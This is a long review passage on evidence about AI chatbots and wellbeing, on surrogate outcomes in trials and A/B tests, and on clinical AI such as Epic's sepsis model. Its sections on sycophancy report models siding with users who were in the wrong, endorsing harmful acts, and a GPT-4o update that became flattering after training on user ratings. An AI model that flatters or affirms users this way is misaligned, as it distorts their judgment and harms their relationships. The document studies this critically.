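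Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the average change in score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so even the immediate difference is small, and the narrow interval makes a sizeable lasting benefit over the hobby chat unlikely. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of participants became markedly more depressed or anxious, so there was no sign that the averages concealed harm to a minority.

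The immediate drop is relative to the hobby group, so it does not mean that people felt worse after the conversation than before it. Luettgau and colleagues also write that the conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing, so the hobby chats may have boosted it more. Thinking about a problem is usually less pleasant than talking about a hobby, but it can still be worth doing.

### What the hobby group changes

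Without the hobby group, the trial would have looked like a success for AI advice. Three quarters of participants followed the advice. When asked whether it had made them feel better, they answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not followed it, and their wellbeing scores had improved more.

The same things happened to people who had talked about hobbies.

| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
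|---|---|---|
| Participants who said they followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much more helpful followers rated the advice than non-followers did (points out of 5) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' wellbeing had improved by the follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Followers in the advice groups gained no more than followers in the hobby group. If advice on serious problems had caused the improvement, they should have gained more, so something the groups had in common is a better explanation. People who act on suggestions may already be ready to change, or they may give the answers they think researchers want. Following almost any sensible suggestion may also do people some good.

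The hobby group also limits the negative conclusion, because its participants used the same chatbot and received advice too, at a rate of about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Nobody in the trial went without a conversation. If wellbeing had risen equally in all nine groups, the cause could have been a benefit of talking to a chatbot about anything, or just the passing of a bad week. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with people who talked to a friend, or to nobody. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes is better for wellbeing than discussing a hobby with it, but it doesn't show whether either is better than no conversation.

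### When people prefer the worse adviser

People give higher ratings to sycophantic assistants, which agree with them or flatter them excessively, than to more helpful ones. Ratings are therefore not a reliable substitute for such trials, though they are cheaper.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

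Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute from the forum and read either a sycophantic or a disapproving reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or disapproving.

After the live conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it.

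The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in these disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The effects did not depend on whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or on whether people were told that a human had written it, although they trusted it more when they believed this. Labels that identify advice as AI-generated are therefore unlikely to protect people from these effects.

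The experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the person had done, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident or had good reasons not to apologise.

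The experiments measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, not wellbeing or what happened to the relationship. They are strong evidence that people can approve of a system that influences their behaviour for the worse, and weaker evidence of lasting harm. The UK trial, which used an ordinary chatbot, found no clear link between overall sycophancy and whether people followed the advice, although an exploratory analysis found that they followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them.

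OpenAI ran into the same problem when an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

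Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval could not have warned OpenAI, because people approve of a flattering model. The testers' impressions were better evidence because they did not depend on whether the model pleased them.

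### An app that did better

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app built around a chatbot that suggests short activities such as journaling, walking or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

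By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness and flourishing scores fell in the waiting-list group but held steady among the app's users. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress. Few of the students were ill at the start, so their clinical scores may have had little room to improve.

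Six of the twelve main outcomes improved by a statistically significant amount. If the app did nothing, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But the same people answered related questions for all twelve outcomes, so the results are not independent evidence. A student who was grateful for the app, or who guessed what the researchers hoped to find, might have answered all the questions slightly more positively.

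Flourish might do no better than a pleasant chatbot with no psychology behind it. Comparing it with a waiting list cannot rule this out, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. In the UK trial, people who chatted about hobbies did as well as those who got advice. There is reason to expect more from Flourish, since students used it for weeks and it directed them towards other people, but only a trial with an active comparison group could confirm this. It would also help if the researchers were independent, because Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises the company and owns shares in it.

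### What personalisation adds

In the UK trial, one design choice, giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details, had a small benefit. With access, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher. This increase brought the personalised groups level with the hobby group, but not ahead of it. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset the negative effect of discussing a problem rather than adding a benefit of its own.

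In *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long survey, and a third had neither. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, whichever version they used. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness or to people's confidence in their ability to cope. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from the personalised versions.

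The study's five main questions concerned closeness, reliance, disclosure, comfort with asking for advice and regret, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the small wellbeing gain in the UK. It does raise a concern about other relationships, because after five days people with the basic chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot used a survey profile did not become less comfortable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend. However, all three groups used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering questions about advice for a week.

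### A year with AI companions

Trials that last days or weeks may miss what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a site where chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other roles. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing. The combined association was small. It predicted that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average in the first survey would have wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

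Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots take time away from other people. In the second survey, a one-unit increase in the intensity of chatbot use, in standard deviations, went with 0.17 less time in company. A one-unit increase in time in company went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed effect:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The calculation would give the same result if the cause ran the other way. Suppose someone's relationship ends between the two surveys. That person may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. Adjusting for wellbeing in the first survey does not help, because the breakup came later. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with the chatbot use thought to reduce it and the wellbeing thought to suffer as a result, so they cannot tell which changed first.

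Another problem is that about 63% of participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users were less likely to return, and people with low wellbeing were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for such differences, but it cannot account for unrecorded causes of dropout.

The design can establish that intensive use tends to last and that, among those who came back, it was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. This makes a harmful effect worth testing for, but it does not show that people who gave up their AI companion would feel better. Someone with little other company might feel worse. A trial that randomly assigned existing users to cut down for several months would test this much better.

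### Training for the longer run

If approval is a poor guide, developers could train assistants on later outcomes instead. The 2026 paper *Position* recommends evaluating assistants with established wellbeing questionnaires. It also proposes that each provider offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. The assistant would have to explain its objections briefly, and users could always overrule it.

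The proposal describes three possible training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would reward single replies for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's point of view. The second would come from a model trained to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. The third would come from following up with people, and would favour conversations that led to less regret or more clarity.

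The signal based on an assistant's behaviour has the same gap as ImpactBench, the benchmark of assistants' behaviour, because someone still has to show that the behaviour leads to better lives. Follow-up questions about users' later wellbeing measure something closer to the outcome, but the answers would be very noisy. In the UK trial, thousands of conversations produced a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who tried to learn from each person's answers would mostly pick up the effects of other things, such as illnesses, pay rises and the weather. Follow-up questions would also require companies to collect sensitive information about their users, so the proposal is to make them optional and keep them to a minimum.

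Another weakness of regret as a training signal is that the assistant can influence it. The man who skipped his sister's wedding will regret it less if a chatbot has convinced him that he did nothing wrong. An assistant trained to reduce regret could therefore learn to flatter, which the proposal is meant to prevent. Any self-report that an assistant can influence has this problem to some degree. Asking the sister about their relationship would be a useful check, because the chatbot has not been talking to her.

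Critics may also object that an assistant trained for people's own good is paternalistic. Letting users choose the coaching mode and overrule its advice answers much of this objection. But users who choose a coach don't choose its definition of a good life, and default settings and labels can also steer people, as conceded in the proposal. Developers could reduce the problem by using goals the user has set, such as drinking less or repairing a friendship, rather than a general wellbeing score.

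Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. The experiments on ideal preferences were more encouraging, because participants were willing to pay for recommendations they enjoyed less.

### A standard for mental-health AI

Regulators may have to decide whether a therapy chatbot is acceptable before anyone has followed its users for years. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose a standard for such decisions. They model it on biological plausibility, a medical developer's argument that a product works through a known causal pathway.

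A developer would have to show that it had written down suitable values for its chatbot, based on the ethical codes that therapists already follow. These values might, for example, require the chatbot to question a distorted belief gently instead of echoing it. The developer would also have to show that training had instilled the values and that monitoring after release would catch any drift from them.

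The standard is well suited to harms that develop slowly. A chatbot can make someone dependent over several months without sending any message that a filter would block. Williams and colleagues want developers to watch for such patterns across conversations, as a supervisor reviews a therapist's cases. Written values also give clinicians and patients something specific to dispute, which makes the charge of hidden paternalism easier to answer.

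Williams and colleagues would require evidence before and after release that a system behaves as specified, but they would leave the choice of measures largely to the developer. The weakness of this approach is that a system can conform to good values without helping anyone. In the UK trial, GPT-4o gave advice that was nearly always safe, and most people acted on it. Yet the people it advised ended up no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies.

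Williams and colleagues admit that the science of alignment is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, and they describe their standard as aspirational. Even in medicine, a plausible mechanism normally supports trial results but does not replace them. A regulator could reasonably require a case of this kind before allowing tests of a chatbot on patients, and still ask for a trial with an active comparison group before accepting that it improves their wellbeing.

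## When does a short-term score predict a long-term outcome?

Following people for months is expensive, and a chatbot developer may want to decide on a new version within weeks. Researchers often use a surrogate, an early measure that predicts how a change will affect a later outcome. For example, users' mood after a week might be a surrogate for their life satisfaction a year later. Medical researchers have long relied on surrogates such as blood pressure and tumour size. According to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for doctors, trials that use them are shorter, smaller and statistically more powerful. But even a plausible surrogate can give a badly wrong prediction of the later outcome.

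### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors are at greater risk of sudden death if the lower chambers of their heart often produce extra beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, but in the 1980s nobody knew whether that saved lives, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested it. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six extra beats an hour but mild or no symptoms. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

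The drugs improved the surrogate, but Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Nonfatal problems such as heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would also have missed the danger.

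The cause of the extra deaths is still uncertain. In *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, Lane and Tinker (2017) describe one proposal that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, which made it easier for a signal to circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. A third drug in CAST, moricizine, gave similar results. A later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on the heart differently, ended early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

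### What a surrogate has to capture

In the same year as CAST's first results, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. An early measure is a surrogate for an outcome only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. If S is the surrogate and Y the outcome, this essentially requires two things:

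- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
- Among people with the same surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference: P(Y | S, treatment) = P(Y | S)

The count of extra heartbeats met the first condition but not the second. Patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats, which should have meant a lower risk of death, yet more of them died. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in a way that the count did not capture.

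The second condition depends on the treatment as well as the surrogate. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs. Similarly, if a week of good mood predicts later wellbeing for users of a journaling app, it may not do so for users of an app that improves mood through flattery.

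*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking the second condition requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. Researchers who have that data no longer need a surrogate for that treatment, and can only hope that the result applies to similar treatments.

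### How a surrogate can carry the whole effect and still mislead

A causal diagram makes these conditions easier to picture, with a dot for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the ideal case, one arrow runs from the treatment to the surrogate and another from the surrogate to the outcome. The diagram for CAST apparently also needs an arrow from the drug to death that bypasses the extra beats.

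In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst result of relying on a surrogate the "surrogate paradox". The treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can be unreliable even when no arrow bypasses it. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a streaming service that wants to predict whether members will keep their subscriptions. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to renew, but the company has no record of how much free time they have. In the diagram, free time is an extra dot with one arrow to viewing and another to renewal.

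Suppose that members with plenty of free time watch 20 hours a month and 95% of them renew, while busy members watch 10 hours and 85% renew. In the company's records, the renewal rate is one percentage point higher for each extra hour of viewing. But suppose an extra hour raises the rate by only 0.2 points, and free time explains the rest. If the company introduces autoplay and everyone watches two more hours a month, it will expect from its records that the renewal rate will rise by 2 points, but the rate will rise by only 0.4.

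Autoplay affects renewals only through viewing, yet Prentice's second condition fails. Among members who watch the same number of hours, those with autoplay tend to have less free time, because autoplay accounts for part of their viewing. They are therefore less likely to renew than those without it.

A short-term score can even rise when the long-term outcome gets worse. Suppose 800 members are certain to renew and 200 are close to cancelling. A redesign makes the first group watch two hours more and the second group one hour less, so average viewing rises by 1.4 hours. If the lost hour leads 5% of the second group to cancel, the company loses ten members. This happens even though extra viewing makes no one cancel, because all of the increase comes from people who would have renewed anyway.

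### The surrogate index

A single early measure is unlikely to capture everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the early measures but has not run long enough to show the outcome. The other is a set of records that contains the early measures and the outcome but need not say who received the treatment. The researcher then takes four steps:

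1. In the records, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures and from background facts such as age.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Average the predictions in each arm of the experiment.
4. Subtract the control average from the treatment average.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 in an experiment. In older school records, each mathematics point is associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point with a rise of 0.25. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

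The method relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: no hidden difference between the arms affects the results. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the early measures and background facts together meet Prentice's second condition.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the records and in the experiment.

The two sets of data cannot show whether the last two assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Its records may come from informative advertisements, where people who click are often interested in the product. The prediction then fails for a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people who don't want to buy anything. Including the time people spend on the seller's website as a second predictor would probably reduce the error. *The Proximal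 Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases where hidden factors affect both the surrogates and the outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-assistance program for welfare recipients in 1980s California. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people to the program or a control group and tracked their employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues set the later results aside and tried to predict them from the first 18 months, using a model fitted to 13,725 people in three other locations.

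| Method | Estimated rise in average employment over nine years |
|---|---|
| Assume that the average effect over the first 18 months lasts | 11.7 percentage points |
| Surrogate index based on the first 18 months | 6.1 percentage points |
| Use all nine years of results | 6.4 percentage points |

The program's effect faded, so the simple assumption gave an estimate nearly twice the actual effect. The index's estimate was close because the model used the relationship between early and later employment elsewhere. The index still needed enough early data, since a version based on only the first three months predicted a rise of 1.1 points.

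The comparability assumption failed a direct test. Among people with similar backgrounds and early results, average employment over the nine years was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than in the other locations. This may have had little effect on the estimated difference between the arms, because an error of the same size in both cancels out. An error that differed between the arms would bias the estimate.

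The index can also help a company decide whom to treat. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used such an index to choose which customers should receive promotions. After the first month, the index's estimates of the promotions' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers to maximise short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

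### How often a two-week test is enough

The largest check is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which examined tests of changes to Netflix's personalisation algorithms. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that gives different versions of a product to different users. The tests covered 1,098 new versions. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual 63-day result.

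The predictions and the 63-day measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every version with a significantly positive predicted result, 79% of those versions would also have had a significantly positive result after 63 days, and none would have been significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of all the versions with significantly positive results after 63 days.

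The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a method that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. In the paper, 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. If both shares are correct, the conclusions differed for at least 7.5% of versions, so agreement was at most 92.5% rather than 95%.

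Some agreement was also inevitable because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. And two months is short compared with the years over which people may come to depend on a product or tire of it.

Missing a third of the successful versions may still be a reasonable trade for faster tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, while shorter tests could increase the number it can run by up to 300%. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas to test and that the gains from separate changes add up.

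### Effects that grow or reverse

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem but publish little about it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants did not consider reversals a common concern. A reversal occurs when a change helps at first and later does harm, or the other way round. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

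The experts thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers. But companies usually stop a test early if the results look very bad or very good, so long tests are not typical either. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The known reversals often involve the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
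|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the feed ranking of a random group | After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, the group was less active overall |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
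| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

A likely explanation is that people respond to clickbait at once but take longer to decide that a site is wasting their time. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches during the first week might have concluded that the worse results were an improvement.

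Pandora, an internet radio company, ran a 21-month trial of how much advertising its listeners would tolerate. The effects after a year were in the same direction as those after two months but could be more than twice as large, so a company that relied on the two-month result would have badly underestimated the harm from extra advertisements. The researchers also estimated the long-term effects from ordinary listening records, without using the random assignment. Even with detailed statistical adjustments, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

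Slow effects are easy to miss altogether. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on how many people visit each day. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, the share visible after t days is

1 − 0.5^(t/30)

That is about 15% after a week and 28% after two weeks.

The experts' standard problem is to predict daily active users in six months from a week of clicks, likes and similar data. Most of the outcomes they discuss are retention, activity or revenue, and even a perfect forecast of these would not show whether a product is good for people. To build a surrogate for wellbeing, researchers would first have to measure the wellbeing of many users months after collecting their short-term data.

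### How many people a trial needs

Small long-term effects are also hard to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. For a trial with two equal arms and 80% power, Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives a standard formula:

people per arm = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × σ² / τ²

Here τ is the true effect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across individuals. The value of z depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With z = 1.96 and d as the effect in standard deviations (τ/σ), the formula becomes 15.68 / d².

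| True effect (standard deviations) | People per arm | Margin of error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | ±0.35 |
| 0.2 | 392 | ±0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | ±0.07 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | ±0.035 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of participants needed. These are the numbers needed at the end of the trial, so if a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 392 per arm has to start with 490. Recruiting extra people does not remove the bias that arises if those who drop out differ between the arms.

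Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. That is small for one person but could matter a great deal across millions. A trial with 392 people per arm would have about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The developer could probably report truthfully that the trial found no significant harm, but that result would be nearly uninformative. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects the trial can rule out. If the estimate were zero, the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out a large harm but not a harm of 0.05. The UK trial of AI advice was informative despite its null result because its interval was much narrower.

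A significant result from a small trial can also overstate the effect. With 392 people per arm, an estimate must be at least 0.14 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true effect. Chou warns that companies that routinely run underpowered experiments miss valuable innovations and overestimate the ones they find.

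Trials that measure rare outcomes must be even larger. CAST could detect its drugs' harm with about 750 patients per arm because the death rate more than doubled. If the drugs had raised the death rate from 3.5% to 4.5%, the trial would have needed about 6,000 patients per arm, according to the formula. Detecting a rise in a subscription service's renewal rate from 90% to 90.1% would take about 1.4 million members per arm.

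These numbers explain why researchers may prefer a surrogate even when they can measure the outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, who studied 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, express the trade-off as

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise)

Alignment is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the surrogate and the true effects on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the random error in a trial's estimate of the effect on the surrogate, divided by the variance of the true effects on the surrogate. Doubling the number of people in the trial halves the noise.

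Suppose that in a small trial, one surrogate has an alignment of 0.9 and noise of 8, and another has an alignment of 0.6 and noise of 0.5. Their quality is 0.30 and 0.49, so the less aligned surrogate is the better choice. With 100 times as many people, their quality becomes 0.87 and 0.60, and the more aligned surrogate is better. A developer with a small trial may therefore do better with a less noisy measure, even if it is less aligned with the outcome, while one with a very large trial should use a measure close to the outcome itself.

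### Preregistration and long holdouts

Early measures often disagree, so researchers can choose the ones they like. Athey and colleagues observe that researchers often play down early outcomes that show no significant effect and weigh the rest by judgment. If a product has no effect and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

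Preregistration limits this freedom. Before the trial starts, the researchers publish the main outcome, when they will measure it, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the results. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* is a checklist for medical trials that use surrogates. For a chatbot, a useful plan would also state the smallest harm that matters and the date of the final follow-up. Otherwise the developer could stop the trial whenever the results looked best. In YouTube's test, stopping after three weeks and stopping after three months would have led to opposite conclusions about watch time.

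A surrogate can be preregistered and still fail to predict the outcome. Planning the heartbeat counts more carefully would not have changed the number of deaths in CAST. Researchers have to wait for the outcome to find out whether a surrogate works.

Platforms measure long-term effects with holdouts, in which a random group of users goes without a change for months or years after everyone else receives it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least a few long experiments. But companies tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes, and may keep updating the product during the holdout, so the final result reflects a series of changes rather than the original one alone.

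A collection of long experiments can also correct for free time, the hidden common cause in the streaming example. The company calculates each experiment's effect on viewing and on renewals, then compares these effects across experiments rather than comparing members who watch more with members who watch less. Random assignment balances free time between the arms on average. If the experiments affect renewals only through viewing, the relationship between the two effects should therefore be close to the true 0.2 points per hour, not the misleading 1 point.

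Chance can bring the problem back if one arm happens to contain more people with free time, because both its viewing and its renewals will look better. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding more small experiments does not remove this bias. They propose randomly splitting the people in each experiment into groups, then measuring the effect on viewing in one group and the effect on renewals in another. Chance imbalances between the arms in one group are then unrelated to those in the other.

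The relationship may still fail for a new kind of change. One workshop participant described a company finding that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise without the later increase, a simple case of overoptimisation. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the same kind of experiments as those used to develop it, and that it can go out of date.

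Holdouts also leave some people without an improvement. Facebook's group had weaker protection against clickbait for two years. A long trial of a chatbot's effect on wellbeing would therefore need a rule for stopping early, just as CAST's researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide when the excess deaths became clear.

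## What do deaths, crashes, meter readings and shipped software show?

Researchers in CAST discovered the danger of the trial's drugs by counting deaths. AI systems in medicine, driving, energy and software also affect outcomes that people can count, and developers in each field usually have their own score to compare with the count. A fair comparison also requires the exposure, meaning the number of patients, miles or hours in which an event could have happened. It also requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened over the same exposure without the system.

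### A sepsis warning that often came late

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before their staff do. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

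In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

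The gap came largely from how Epic labelled sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alerts. Raising the threshold would also miss more cases, and it could not improve the AUC, which covers every threshold.

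In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing of predictions matters. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
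| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors already suspecting sepsis. Part of the fall in performance may reflect how little information exists early in a stay. But an alert is most useful before anyone has acted, and the table shows that the model did no better than chance at that point.

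Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time the outside evidence supports the company's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the new model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital visits. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

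False alerts remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis.

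In all of these studies, the outcome is a diagnosis that researchers worked out from records. The 2026 study's definition of that diagnosis depends partly on whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. None of the studies tested whether the alerts reduce deaths.

### Fewer judged errors, similar recovery

AI Consult is a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, the tool reads it and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

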